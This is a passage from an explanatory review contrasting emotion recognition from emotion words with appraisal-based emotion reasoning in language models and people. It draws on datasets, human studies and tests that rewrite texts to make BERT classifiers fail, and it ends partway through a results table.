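# Emotion recognition and emotion reasoning in language models: emotional words versus inference from the situation

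## What is the difference between recognising an emotion and reasoning to one?

A text can convey that someone is angry by naming the feeling, or by describing what happened to them and leaving the feeling out. Two invented texts about the same anger show the difference:

> Ines was furious with Tom.

> For two years Ines covered Tom's shifts so that he could look after his mother. On Friday she learned that Tom had told their manager it was Ines who kept missing work.

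Most readers would answer "anger" for both. They can get this from the word "furious" in the shorter text. The longer text doesn't name a feeling, so a reader has to infer it from the lie, what Ines had done for Tom, and some idea of how people react to betrayal.

Emotion recognition means predicting the emotion that a text names or conveys, typically from words that name an emotion or are close synonyms for one, such as "furious" or "grief". Emotion reasoning means inferring what a person feels from their situation, goals and expectations when the text does not name the feeling. A language model may well output "anger" for both texts about Ines, and the label alone does not show how the model reached that answer.

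Yeo and Jaidka (2025), in *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal*, separate the two by the evidence an observer uses. They say recognition typically relies on "perceptual features (i.e. emotional words)", while reasoning draws on abstract information about the context. They made the distinction because language models represent context to some extent, but it was unclear whether the models reason about a person's feelings or merely pick up the emotional words. They also link recognition to what psychologists call System 1 thinking, which is fast and automatic, and reasoning to System 2 thinking, which is slow and deliberate. For models this is an analogy, since the distinction describes human effort.

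Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models*, draw a similar contrast between perception and reasoning. Recognition tasks involve labelling an emotion from a face, voice or text alone. Understanding an emotion also requires a theory of how feelings depend on what people want and believe. In their example, Amy wants to attend the local state college, but her parents prefer a private one. If the private college admits her and the state college rejects her, she is disappointed. If she had shared her parents' preference, the same outcome would have pleased her.

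The two contrasts do not match exactly. A story that states Amy's wishes and her results contains every fact about Amy that the reader needs, so in a sense the answer is "in the stimulus". But no single phrase reveals it. The reader has to combine the goal and the outcome, and this step is probably the best mark of reasoning in both accounts.

### What an emotion label refers to

To judge whether a model got an emotion right, we need to know what the label describes. It could be the emotion the text names, the one its writer conveys, the one a character feels, or the one a reader feels.

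A text can name an emotion that nobody in it feels. Étienne, Battistelli and Lecorvé (2024), in *Emotion Identification for French in Written Texts*, trained a classifier on French writing for children. One of their sentences, translated, is "Traditionally, children wear scary costumes." It is labelled fear because of the word "scary", though no one in the sentence is afraid.

Many datasets aim instead at what the writer or speaker conveys. In *SemEval-2025 Task 11*, Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues (2025) ran a competition on more than 30 languages and defined emotion recognition as predicting the emotion most people believe the speaker might have felt. Morozov, Mogilevskii and Shirnin (2025), who entered the competition, point out in *Empaths at SemEval-2025 Task 11* that this target differs from both the speaker's true emotion and the emotion the text evokes in the reader. The definition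 also doesn't restrict the method, so a system could reach the majority's answer through emotion words or through inference about the speaker and score the same.

The emotion a writer conveys can differ from the emotion the writer felt. *Uncovering the Limits of Text-based Emotion Detection* (2021) compares labels from readers with labels that writers chose for their own posts. It reports that on average only 1.81 of the five readers assigned to a post chose the most common label. A trained model matched the writers' own labels slightly better than the human readers did.

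The relevant emotion in the story about Ines is the character's. *CAREBench* (Sun, Gross and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,000 accounts of real events from people who had lived through them and had labelled their own feelings. Five outside observers also labelled each of 500 of those accounts. The observers chose fewer emotions than the people concerned, but picked "lonely", "panicked", "guilty" and "confused" relatively more often. So a model can agree with observers and still be wrong about what the person felt, or disagree with them and be right.

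A reader's emotion can differ from the writer's. "Italy defeats France in the World Cup Final" may be neutral for the journalist who wrote it, but it will please Italians and upset the French. Buechel and Hahn (2022) use this example in *EmoBank* to explain why they had about 10,000 English sentences rated once for the writer's emotion and once for the reader's. Raters agreed slightly more about the reader's emotion (average correlation 0.63) than the writer's (0.61). Bostan, Kim and Klinger (2019), in *GoodNewsEveryone*, describe a poetry corpus whose creators told annotators to label the reader's emotion and disregard the author's and the characters'.

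Such instructions matter for any test of reasoning. A reader of the longer text may feel pity for Ines. If annotators report their own reaction and label the text "sadness", a model that correctly infers her anger will be marked wrong.

### How models produce a label, and how researchers score it

Nearly all the systems discussed here are transformers, neural networks that take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from other tokens into each list, so the numbers for "cold" differ depending on whether it appears beside "coffee" or "reply". Training adjusts a transformer language model's internal weights so that it better predicts missing or upcoming tokens in a very large body of text. Whatever the model has learned about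 "furious" or "funeral" comes from the texts in which those words occur.

Researchers get emotion labels out of such a model in two main ways, fine-tuning and prompting. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on examples that people have labelled. Étienne and colleagues started from CamemBERT, a French model with 110 million weights, replaced its final word-prediction layer with a layer that has one output per label, and trained the whole network on 19,553 labelled sentences. Prompting changes no weights. The researcher writes an instruction, perhaps with a few examples, and takes the model's continuation as its answer. In *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?*, Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026) used a very short prompt, the text followed by "the emotion implied is:", and compared the model's scores for six emotion words as the next token.

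Whether a model is fine-tuned or prompted bears on whether it reasons to an emotion. A fine-tuned classifier learns whatever distinguishes the labels in its training set. If most of the angry examples contain "angry" or "furious", it can label them from those words, and training does little to make it learn subtler cues. A prompted model relies on its original training, which included many emotion words and many descriptions of emotional events.

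Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. It means little without the chance level, the score expected from random guessing, which is 50% with two equally likely options, 25% with four and about 17% with six. Accuracy can also mislead when one answer is much more common than the others. Only 17.6% of the test sentences of Étienne and colleagues express any emotion, so a program that always answered "no emotion" would be right more than 82% of the time.

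For that reason many studies report F1, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the texts a model labels "anger" that really are anger, and recall is the share of the real anger texts that it finds. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when precision and recall are both high. The results for GPT-3.5, a prompted model long since superseded, show why this is useful. On the emotion categories in the French data, its recall was 0.70 but its precision was only 0.11, because it found most cases of an emotion by predicting that emotion almost everywhere. Its F1 was 0.17, compared with 0.42 for the fine-tuned classifier. Both are macro F1 scores, which average the F1 for each emotion so that a rare emotion counts as much as a common one.

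F1 has no fixed chance level, so scores need to be compared with a simple baseline. Muhammad and colleagues report that a baseline that always gives the majority answer scored a macro F1 of 0.367 on the English part of the SemEval competition. A fine-tuned RoBERTa, a transformer of the same type as CamemBERT, scored 0.708, and the two best entries each scored 0.823.

### Cues from explicit to implicit

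Texts give away feelings more or less openly. Five kinds of cue, applied to Ines, run from the most explicit to the least:

| Cue | Example | What a reader has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion word | Ines was furious. | The meaning of the word |
| Bodily sign or behaviour | Ines slammed the drawer, and her hands shook. | Which feelings make people do this |
| Appraisal word | Ines thought the decision was unfair. | Which feeling usually goes with that judgement |
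| Event with a usual emotion | Tom lied about Ines to their manager. | How people usually feel after such an event |
| Event whose meaning depends on goals | The manager moved Ines to the night shift. | What Ines wanted and expected |

The ranking adapts the linguist Raphaël Micheli's division of emotional expression into three modes, which Bonard and Cortal (2024) describe in *Improving Language Models for Emotion Analysis*. A labelled emotion is named by a word ("I am happy today"). A displayed emotion shows in the form of the utterance, through interjections and punctuation ("Ah! That's great!"). A suggested emotion comes from the description of a situation ("She gave me a gift"). Étienne and colleagues add a behavioural mode for crying, smiling or slapping someone. Displayed emotion is hard to place in the table because "Damn!" shows that the speaker feels something but not whether the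 feeling is pleasant.

A text that states a person's appraisal of an event leaves the reader less to infer about their emotion. An appraisal is an evaluation of the event, for example as unfair, unexpected or helpful to a goal, and psychologists who hold appraisal theory trace emotions to such evaluations. Some of the stories that Yeo and Jaidka gave to models contain the sentence "John thinks that the outcome is unfair". That sentence has no emotion word, but Gemma 7B, a small open model, gave high anger ratings whenever a story included it, regardless of what the players had done to each other.

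Two rows in the table describe events, and the most important distinction for what follows is whether the event has a usual emotion. A death in the family does, so a reader who knows nothing else about the mourner will guess sadness and mostly be right. A move to the night shift does not, because it is bad news for a parent of small children and good news for someone who studies by day. Bonard and Cortal give an extreme case, the remark "The ship has black sails." On its own, it expresses no emotion. When Aegeus says it in the Greek legend, it expresses despair, because he takes the black sails to mean that his son Theseus is dead.

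The difficulty of a cue for a classifier follows this order only roughly. Étienne and colleagues' classifier detected whether a sentence used a given mode with an F1 of 0.81 for labelled emotion, 0.70 for displayed, 0.63 for behavioural and 0.45 for suggested. The order was less consistent when the classifier had to identify the emotion itself. For fear, F1 fell from 0.63 when the emotion was labelled to 0.34 when it was suggested. But the classifier identified anger best from behaviour (0.60), and did slightly worse with labels (0.29) than with suggestion (0.35). The "suggested" mode also covers only situations that social convention ties to a feeling, so these scores reveal little about events like the night shift, where the emotion depends on a person's goals.

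### Three explanations for a correct answer

Suppose a model answers "anger" to the longer text about Ines. Three explanations are available.

The word-matching explanation is that a model identifies an emotion from emotion words alone. Word matching is the oldest approach to the problem. A program can do it by counting the words in a text that appear in an emotion lexicon, such as the NRC Emotion Lexicon, which links words to emotions. Such a program finds nothing useful in the longer text, so a model that only matches words should either fail there or get the answer by luck.

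Under the situation association explanation, a model has learned which emotion usually goes with a type of event, such as grief with a funeral or anger with a betrayal. Tom's lie is a familiar type of event, so such a model answers "anger" without using Ines's particular hopes.

Appraisal-based inference is the explanation that a model infers an emotion by combining a person's goals and beliefs with the outcome. Ines wanted her manager's good opinion and had done Tom a long favour, and Tom knowingly caused her harm she didn't deserve. Together, these facts point to anger.

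Situation association and appraisal-based inference give the same answer here, so a correct label doesn't show which one a model used. In the night shift example, their answers differ if the text adds that Ines had asked for night work since spring so that she could attend classes. A model that combines goal and outcome should then switch from annoyance to relief, while a model that relies only on how people usually react to a move to nights should still predict annoyance. Sun and colleagues make a very similar distinction between "associative" and "appraisal-based" reasoning. In their experiments, some models, including Llama 3.1 8B, predicted negative emotions reasonably well but changed their predictions only weakly when the researchers swapped one person's interpretation of the event for another's. The newer GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded more strongly.

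Much of the recent work on models' internals has focused on word matching. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations to find out what information they hold. Keeman (2026) argues in *AIPsy-Affect* that when a probe separates "I am furious" from a neutral sentence, the model may have detected either anger or the word "furious". Keeman's remedy is a set of 192 short scenes that evoke an emotion without using any emotion word, each matched with a neutral version in which nothing emotional happens. In one pair, a father looks at the statement for his daughter's college fund. In the emotional version his brother has secretly emptied the account, and in the neutral version the balance has grown by four percent.

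A model that tells such pairs apart cannot be relying on emotion words, but removing those words rules out only that explanation. The emotional scene still contains an event with a usual emotion, and a model that has learned "relative steals savings, victim is angry" will pass without using any information about what this father wanted. Keeman's own checks support this. A standard sentiment lexicon still scored the emotional scenes differently from their neutral counterparts because of words that named no emotion, including "death", "died" and "wrong".

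Topic is another confound, which the design does more to control. If every grief text were about a bereavement, a model could get grief right by spotting the topic. Keeman therefore spread each emotion over six kinds of situation, including financial betrayal, caregiving and inheritance, so a scene about money may evoke rage, grief or terror. This prevents a model from inferring the emotion from the topic alone, but it could still use the type of event, since a theft by a relative tends to provoke anger whether the topic is savings or an inheritance.

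Distinguishing situation association from appraisal-based inference requires texts that keep the event fixed and change the person's goal, as in Amy's case. Even then, the distinction is blurry. A model might have learned the very general regularity that people are disappointed when they do not get what they want, and apply it to Amy. One could call this an association, but one could also describe appraisal-based inference as correctly applying a regularity about goals and outcomes to a new case. The dispute is partly about terminology, so it is more useful to ask whether the model's answer changes only with the event or also with the goal, the expectation and the person to blame.

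### Is it a fault to use emotion words?

One objection to this suspicion of emotion words is that they are good evidence. If Ines writes that she is furious, a reader who concludes that she is angry has made no mistake. It would be foolish to ignore her word and infer the feeling from her circumstances instead. We don't fault people for reading this way, so it seems unfair to fault a model.

Bonard and Cortal's account of how people interpret each other partly supports this objection. They contrast a "dictionary" view of communication, in which sender and receiver share a code that pairs signs with meanings, with a "detective" view, in which the receiver infers the likeliest meaning from all the evidence. That evidence includes the code, expectations about how people behave, and the knowledge the two parties share. Emotion words belong to the code, and a competent reader uses them. But the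 code often fits more than one feeling, and a reader who has only the code then can't tell which one is meant.

The complaint is therefore about reliance on emotion words when they are missing or misleading. *Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) illustrates the missing case with a scene in which a kitchen table is set for two, one plate is untouched, the coffee is cold, and a man's photograph and a small urn sit across from the woman's seat. People see grief at once, but a keyword-based sentiment program finds no emotion word and matches only "cold", which describes the coffee.

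Sarcasm, such as "Thrilled for you, really," is an everyday example of words that mislead about emotion. Restraint can mislead too. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) describes a workplace scene in which a senior employee dismisses a junior colleague's proposal as "immature" without giving specifics. The junior replies, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most of the models labelled this as grievance, but the correct label was aversion or dissatisfaction. On the Chinese test items, GPT-5 scored 66.94 for apparent emotions and 57.60 for hidden ones, while Claude scored 66.95 and 48.16. These drops are consistent with reliance on surface wording but don't prove it, since hidden emotions may simply be harder to identify. In the workplace scene, the models plausibly misread the situation, and no emotion word prompted their error.

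Keeman compares the problem to a depression questionnaire that detects only patients who say "I am depressed". It would look excellent when tested on a group of such patients, but it would miss those who describe sleepless nights and unanswered calls without using the word. According to Keeman, most studies of models' emotional internals use text collections that resemble the first group, because their examples mark the target emotion with a word.

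## How do people work out an emotion that nobody has named?

Readers of the scene with the urn and the untouched plate know that the woman is grieving, although her grief is never mentioned. Appraisal theory, which holds that emotions arise from a person's own evaluation of events, partly explains how they know. Other researchers study how observers infer that evaluation. Observers can predict emotions consistently even if they are wrong about how emotions arise, so these studies show how people reason about feelings and provide only indirect evidence of what anyone feels.

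### One event, several emotions

Magda Arnold and Richard Lazarus introduced appraisal theories in the 1960s, and Phoebe Ellsworth, Klaus Scherer and others developed them from the early 1980s. *Emotions Represent Evaluative Properties Unconsciously* counts needs, values and desires among the goals against which people appraise events. The event alone therefore doesn't settle the emotion. Suppose that a school cancels its play, and that Lena, the teacher directing it, hears the news. What she feels depends on details that "the school cancelled the play" leaves out:

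| Appraisal | One version of the story | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Goal fit | Lena had looked forward to the play: disappointment | Lena had dreaded the play: relief |
| Responsibility | A storm flooded the hall: sadness | Lena forgot to book the hall: guilt |
| Fairness | The hall failed a safety inspection: disappointment | The head teacher promised Lena the hall, then rented it out: anger |
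| Control | Lena thinks she can still find another hall: frustration | Lena thinks nothing she does will help: disappointment |
| Expectedness | The news came an hour before the performance: shock | Rumours had gone round for weeks: resignation |

Lena loses the same thing whether the hall floods or she forgets to book it. If she forgot, she believes she caused the loss and let her pupils down, and that belief separates guilt from sadness. Anger and disappointment both follow a frustrated hope, but if Lena is angry, she blames someone who could and should have acted differently. Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023), in *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, link such differences to comparisons with what might have happened. Disappointment and relief depend on how events outside a person's control could have gone, while regret, guilt and embarrassment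 depend on how the person could have acted.

Appraisals also work in combination. Gandhi and colleagues paired appraisals and used theory to assign an emotion to each combination. Someone who gets what they wanted should feel joyful if they had control over the result and grateful if they had none. Someone who doesn't get it should feel frustrated if they had control and disappointed if they had none. They also paired safety with expectedness, so that someone should feel resigned after a bad outcome they expected and devastated after one they didn't.

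These schemes only partly match people's answers. In the stories about safety and expectedness, the emotion that the theory assigned matched the majority's choice only 41% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Participants agreed with the majority 69% of the time, so they shared an understanding of the stories that the scheme did not capture.

Vocabulary may be part of the difficulty. According to *Human Emotion Experiences Can Be Predicted on Theoretical Grounds*, appraisals can produce an almost unlimited variety of feelings, and people probably choose a word by comparing their feeling with a typical case. Houlihan and colleagues cite a classifier that was given people's ratings of 25 appraisals for each of 6,000 real events. It chose from 14 emotions and matched the one the person had reported for 51% of the events, which is far above chance but still wrong almost half the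 time.

### Predicting an emotion from a situation

Observers make a forward inference when they reason from a situation to the emotion it will cause. Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2015), in *Affective cognition*, propose that people do this with a lay theory, a connected set of beliefs about what causes emotions and what emotions make people do. They argue that there are far too many possible situations for anyone to store a likely feeling for each. Spilling a coffee, missing a bus and falling off a bicycle have little in common on the surface, but an observer can see all of them as unexpected losses. Someone who relied only on situation association would need to have seen each type of event before.

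Ong and colleagues tested the idea with a gambling game simple enough to put into numbers. They showed 100 people a stick figure spinning a wheel with three possible prizes, and asked how happy, sad, angry, surprised, fearful, disgusted, content and disappointed the figure felt. They then tried seven features of the spin as predictors of these ratings. For most of the emotions, three features were enough:

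- the amount the figure won
- the prediction error, which is the amount won minus the average prize to expect from that wheel
- the size of the prediction error regardless of its sign

The prediction error explains why the same prize can please one person and disappoint another. Take a wheel with prizes of $25, $60 and $100, and invent the sizes of the sectors. If the $100 sector fills half the wheel and the others a quarter each, the expected prize is $71.25, and a win of $60 falls $11.25 short. If the $25 sector fills half the wheel instead, the expected prize is $52.50, and the same $60 is $7.50 better than expected. The equation for happiness combines the three features:

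happiness = c0 + c1 × win + c2 × PE + c3 × |PE| + noise

Here PE is the prediction error, and the researchers estimated the constants c0 to c3 from the ratings. The |PE| term lets a shortfall change happiness more than an equally large surplus does, and participants did react more strongly to shortfalls. The other candidates, such as how narrowly the pointer missed a better prize, added little once these three were in the equation. Surprise was an exception because it also depended on how likely the prize had been.

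A wheel of fortune game can vary how well an outcome fits a player's goals and how expected it is, but nobody in the game makes a choice or treats anyone unfairly. *Neural Representations of Emotion Are Organized around Abstract Event Features* (Skerry and Saxe, 2015) covered more appraisals with 200 short stories, each describing a situation that would cause one of 20 emotions. In one story, a company announces huge payroll cuts, and the next day Naomi's boss calls her into his office and has her close the door. Readers choosing among the 20 emotions picked the intended one 65% of the time, compared with 5% by chance.

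Other participants rated the events in the stories on 38 features drawn from appraisal theory, such as whether someone had caused the situation intentionally or by accident. Skerry and Saxe trained a classifier on these ratings and tested it on stories it had not seen. It chose the right emotion 57% of the time, close to the readers' 65%. Classifiers that used ratings of six basic emotions, or of how pleasant and intense the experience was, scored significantly lower. The appraisal features seem to contain most of the information readers need to tell the 20 emotions apart. But people supplied the ratings, so the result doesn't explain how readers get from Naomi's closed door to "this threatens her job and she can't prevent it".

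Skerry and Saxe also scanned the brains of 22 people as they read the stories, to test which account best predicted which emotions would produce similar patterns of activity. In two regions of the medial prefrontal cortex, an area people use to think about other minds, similarity in appraisals predicted similarity in activity better than any rival account. One rival was a simple form of word matching that compared how often each word occurred in the stories. In the upper of the two regions, the average correlation was 0.08 for appraisals and 0.02 for word frequencies. Both are small because single brain scans are noisy. In a neighbouring region, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, word frequencies fit best.

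A list of features also leaves out the order of events. In Skerry and Saxe's example, one person eats a whole cake and then swears to keep to a diet, while another swears first and then eats the cake. The first person may feel determined and the second probably feels guilty, though both did the same two things.

Houlihan and colleagues built a computer model that does represent such causes. They used *Golden Balls*, a British television show whose final round is a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Two players secretly choose to split or steal a pot of money. If both split, each takes half. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. After learning how the game worked, 554 people saw a photograph of a player, the size of the pot and both players' choices, then rated how strongly the pictured player would feel each of 20 emotions.

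The computer model makes the same prediction in three steps. Suppose that Arthur splits and Bella steals.

1. The model infers what Arthur wants and believes from his choice. A player who splits probably cares about fairness as well as money, and probably expects his opponent to split too. Houlihan and colleagues call this inverse planning, because it reasons from an action back to the motives behind it.
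2. It computes Arthur's appraisals from those motives. He got less than he expected, he ended up worse off than Bella, and he would have won half the pot if she had chosen differently.
3. It converts the appraisals into emotions, using weights that the researchers estimated from the 554 people's ratings.

Observers expect an exploited player like Arthur to feel envy and contempt. If both players steal, Arthur still goes home with nothing, but observers expect him to feel more regret. They expect a player who steals from a cooperative opponent to feel guilt. The money alone can't explain these differences. For a given pot, people predicted about as much joy for a player who split it as for one who stole it all and won twice as much.

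Houlihan and colleagues compared the model's output with the answers of another 1,512 people, measuring agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect. The full model scored 0.85. It scored 0.76 without inferring motives from the player's choice, and 0.66 when it considered only money. The money-only version largely failed on envy, guilt, gratitude and respect.

The most direct evidence that observers reason about the particular person is that their predictions changed when the event stayed the same but the player was different. The 1,512 people also read a short description of each player, such as "Software engineer at Google" or a city council member about to run for the state senate. They thought the engineer minded being taken advantage of more than the council member did, so they predicted more envy for the engineer when the opponent stole. The full model's predictions of such shifts correlated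 with people's at 0.47, compared with 0.11 and 0.15 for the two reduced versions. A correlation of 0.47 is modest, but people also disagreed with each other about many of the players.

Houlihan and colleagues did not check whether the players really felt envy or guilt. Observers may also disagree about the same outcome. Han, Yau and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge-based Emotion Recognition using Large Language Models*, described a similar game to people, of whom 32% thought the exploited player would feel sadness and 29% anger. Researchers now give language models the prisoner's dilemma, and stories like Amy's, to see whether the models' answers resemble people's.

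### Working back from an emotion to its cause

People also make the backward inference, from an emotion to the situation that caused it. If Amy's friend knows which college she wanted and sees that she is disappointed, the friend can infer that it rejected her. A lay theory should allow this, because beliefs about what causes sadness are also beliefs about what a sad person may have been through. Bayes' rule states the relation:

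P(outcome | emotion) = P(emotion | outcome) × P(outcome) / P(emotion)

P(A | B) means the probability of A given B. P(emotion | outcome) is the forward inference, P(outcome) is how likely the outcome was before anyone saw the emotion, and P(emotion) is how common the emotion is across all possible outcomes.

Ong and colleagues illustrate the rule with a friend whom you find crying. Failing an exam would make her sad, but she no longer takes classes. The numbers below are invented to show the calculation, and assume that exactly one of the three things happened today:

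| What happened | Probability beforehand | Probability of sadness if it happened | Product of the two | Probability given that she is sad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She failed an exam | 0.001 | 0.60 | 0.0006 | 2% |
| She quarrelled with her partner | 0.050 | 0.30 | 0.0150 | 60% |
| Neither | 0.949 | 0.01 | 0.0095 | 38% |

The products add up to about 0.025, which is P(emotion), and dividing each product by that sum gives the last column. A failed exam is the least likely explanation, even though it is the most reliable cause of sadness in the table. If we knew she was a student in exam season, with a 10% chance of having failed an exam today and the same 5% chance of a quarrel, the probability that a failed exam caused the same sadness would rise to 72%.

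To see whether people reason this way, Ong and colleagues covered the wheel and showed a new group of 122 people only the eight emotions that the figure felt after the spin. The participants judged how likely each prize was. The researchers predicted these judgements with Bayes' rule, using the equations from the first experiment for the forward inference and the size of each sector as the prior probability of its prize. They adjusted only one number, for noise, to fit the new data. The predictions correlated with people's judgements at 0.81. The judgements of two random halves of the participants correlated at 0.90, so a better theory could improve the predictions only a little.

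The same approach describes how people combine cues. In another experiment, 465 people saw the prize, the figure's facial expression or both. To predict the judgements based on both, Ong and colleagues multiplied the probability of an emotion given the prize by its probability given the face, then divided by how common the emotion is, because both probabilities already reflect this. Under this rule, a clear expression affects the prediction more than an ambiguous one. The combined prediction correlated with people's ratings at 0.81, compared with 0.73 for the face alone and 0.69 for the prize alone. A final experiment, with spoken remarks in place of faces, gave a similar result. People therefore seem to treat what someone says about a feeling as evidence to weigh alongside the situation.

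Good reasoning of this kind can still give wrong answers. In *Reasoning about the antecedents of emotions*, Houlihan, Ong and colleagues (2022) showed 93 people silent five-second clips of real *Golden Balls* players learning the result, and asked them to guess which of the four outcomes had occurred. The viewers were right 36.6% of the time, against a chance level of 25%. When both players had stolen, only 15.9% of guesses were correct, and viewers usually thought both had split.

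The researchers compared two explanations of these mistakes, which they call emotion recognition and emotion reasoning. Recognition here means comparing a player's expression with the expressions that actually accompany each outcome. Reasoning means judging which emotions the player's expression seems to show, then asking which outcome would be expected to cause them. Predictions based on reasoning correlated with the viewers' guesses at 0.88, and those based on recognition at 0.71. This is evidence against the idea that viewers match expressions to accurate patterns, but viewers who had learned a wrong pattern, such as "a smile means a shared win", could make the same mistakes.

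### Do readers infer emotions without being asked?

All these experiments required people to make a judgement about somebody, but someone who reads a story for its own sake may infer a character's feelings only vaguely, or not at all. According to constructionist theories of reading, readers infer characters' emotional reactions as they go, because these reactions make the plot coherent. Minimalists argue that readers without a special purpose make only the inferences that connect neighbouring sentences or come readily to mind.

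*Emotion inferences during reading comprehension* (Gygax, Tapiero and Carruzzo, 2007) describes experiments from 1992 in which Gernsbacher, Goldsmith and Robertson timed people reading stories that each implied an emotion. A later sentence contained either the matching emotion word, such as "guilty", or its opposite, such as "proud". People read the sentence faster when the word matched. When the researchers replaced the opposite with a wrong word of the same general tone, such as "angry" where the story implied boredom, the difference in reading time shrank but remained significant. They concluded that readers infer specific emotions.

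Gygax, Oakhill and Garnham (2003), in *The representation of characters' emotional responses*, doubted this, because the wrong words in the earlier work were clearly wrong. They adapted the stories and compared the original word, such as "sad", with a synonym ("depressed"), a merely similar feeling ("useless") and a mismatch ("happy"). People read the mismatch more slowly than the other three, which they read equally fast. In 2004 the researchers made the stories longer or more ambiguous, to push readers towards one emotion, but reading times for the fitting words still didn't differ. Yet when participants had to pick the best word from a list, they tended to pick the original. A test that offers a list of emotions may therefore show what people conclude when they have to choose, and overstate how much they infer as they read.

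By 2007, Gygax and colleagues had come to question whether reading times show that a reader has inferred an emotion. A reader who has just seen "The weather is nice" can easily take in "I take the train" without having inferred a train journey. Similarly, a fitting emotion word may be easy to take in even if the reader had not thought of the emotion. Gygax et al. (2007) therefore added control stories to measure how easily readers take in sentences with no emotional content. They concluded that readers represent a character's likely behaviour, such as clenching a fist, more clearly than the emotion itself. Since several emotions can share a behaviour, this would explain why "sad" and "useless" fit equally well.

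Brain scans by Skerry and Saxe suggest that the inference can be more specific than reading times indicate. In the scanner, participants rated how intense the character's experience was, without having to name an emotion. Patterns of brain activity still distinguished the 20 emotions better than chance, though far less accurately than readers who chose from a list. But the rating task kept participants' attention on the character's feelings, which ordinary reading may not do.

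## How much do emotion classifiers depend on emotion words?

A classifier can score well on most standard emotion tests without inferring unnamed feelings the way people can, because many of the test texts contain words that reveal the emotion.

### Why standard collections reward word matching

*GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020) is a widely used dataset of 58,009 English Reddit comments, each labelled by at least three raters. The raters chose the emotions they thought the writer was expressing from a list of 27, or picked "neutral". The comments are at most 30 tokens long, and raters saw each one without the discussion it came from. They usually knew little about the writer's situation, so they had to judge the emotion mostly from the wording.

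The researchers also scored how strongly individual words are associated with each emotion. Scores above 3 are highly significant. "Love" scored 76 for love, "thanks" 75 for gratitude and "lol" 66 for amusement. For grief, only "died" (6) and "RIP" (4) scored above 3.

They then fine-tuned BERT, an early transformer from Google, on the comments. It did best on emotions with such obvious markers, with an F1 of 0.86 for gratitude, 0.80 for amusement and 0.78 for love. It did worst on grief (0), relief (0.15) and realization (0.21), and averaged 0.46 over all the categories. We would expect this pattern if BERT relied on matching words, but grief, relief and realization are also the rarest emotions in the comments, so BERT had few examples to learn from.

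Sosea and Caragea (2020) built the CancerEmo dataset from 25,000 sentences posted on an online forum for people with cancer and their families. They sampled the sentences at random because searching for emotion words would have biased the collection towards those words. Annotators found an emotion in 8,500 of the sentences, and 7,659 of these (90%) contained a word from the NRC Emotion Lexicon (EmoLex). That figure overstates how often people name their feelings, because EmoLex also includes words that are only associated with an emotion. For example, it links "pain" to sadness, but a patient who mentions chest pain is naming a symptom.

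Looking words up in EmoLex is nevertheless a poor way to classify these sentences. A program that gave each sentence the emotions of its EmoLex words had an average F1 of 0.42, compared with 0.71 for a fine-tuned BERT, which had evidently learned more than the lexicon contains. The program assigns fear to the advice "don't be afraid to change doctors", which the annotators judged unemotional, and no emotion to a sentence that begins "I just miss him so much", which they labelled sadness.

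Sosea and Caragea split the test sentences by whether they contained any EmoLex word. BERT's F1 was 0.73 on those that did and 0.66 on those that didn't. The gap was wide for disgust (0.67 against 0.50) and sadness (0.77 against 0.63), but there was none for anger (0.68 on both). F1 also tends to be higher when more of the test items carry the target emotion. By the published counts, about 58% of the sentences with EmoLex words carried it, compared with 22% of those without. The overall gap of 0.07 may therefore overstate how much worse BERT is at recognizing emotion without these words.

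The sentences in the two groups also differ in content. A better test would compare the same message with and without its emotional wording, as Sosea and Caragea tried to do five years later.

### Rewriting texts until BERT fails

Sosea and Caragea (2025), in *Hard Emotion Test Evaluation Sets for Language Models*, made harder versions of the GoEmotions and CancerEmo test sets in four steps:

1. They fine-tuned BERT on each collection's training texts and ran it on test texts. It was right about 1,745 of 3,067 texts from GoEmotions and 1,603 of 2,254 from CancerEmo.
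2. Five students rewrote the texts that BERT had got right. Their instructions were to keep the meaning and the emotion but to express the emotion less explicitly.
3. BERT classified each rewrite straight away, and the student saw its confidence in the correct label.
4. If BERT was now wrong, the student moved on to the next text. If it was still right, the student tried again, up to four times in all.

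In one post that went through all four rounds, the writer has relapsed after seven years "clean" because their wife left, and the correct label is sadness.

| Version | Wording | BERT's confidence in sadness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "Wife left me and I am just broken"; the writer relapsed and is "not seeing a point anymore" | 0.78 |
| First rewrite | "my wife leaving has caused me to relapse" | 0.47 |
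| Second rewrite | The wife's "abandoning me" made the writer "stop being clean" | 0.42 |
| Third rewrite | The wife's "not wanting to be with me" made the writer "stop being clean" | 0.48 |
| Fourth rewrite | The wife's "not wanting to be with me" made the writer "pick up my old habits" | 0.23 |

BERT's confidence fell most when the student removed "broken" and the remark about seeing no point. The next two rewrites hardly changed it, and BERT predicted a different emotion only after the "old habits" rewrite. For other texts, one change was enough. When a student replaced "thank you" with "shout out to you" in a comment labelled gratitude, BERT's confidence in that label dropped from 0.99 to 0.21.

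Sosea and Caragea sorted the texts into three categories:

- An explicit text contains a word that EmoLex links to the labelled emotion, such as "happy" in a text labelled joy.
- An implicit text has no such cue. "Not sure what will happen to me when I get home" is labelled fear.
- A misleading text contains cues for the wrong emotion. "Amazing, I love when the rules change just before the deadline" is labelled anger.

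About half of the GoEmotions texts that BERT originally classified correctly were explicit (886 of 1,745), compared with about a third of those it misclassified. The rewritten texts included 2.5 times as many implicit texts and twice as many misleading ones as the originals.

Sosea and Caragea then tested several models on the rewritten texts. The table gives F1 scores on GoEmotions for BERT, for OPT-IML (an open language model that they fine-tuned on the original training texts) and for ChatGPT with zero-shot prompting (an instruction without examples). Each column covers the texts after that many rounds of rewriting, plus the 1,322 texts that BERT got wrong at the start, which were not rewritten.

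| Model | Original texts | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
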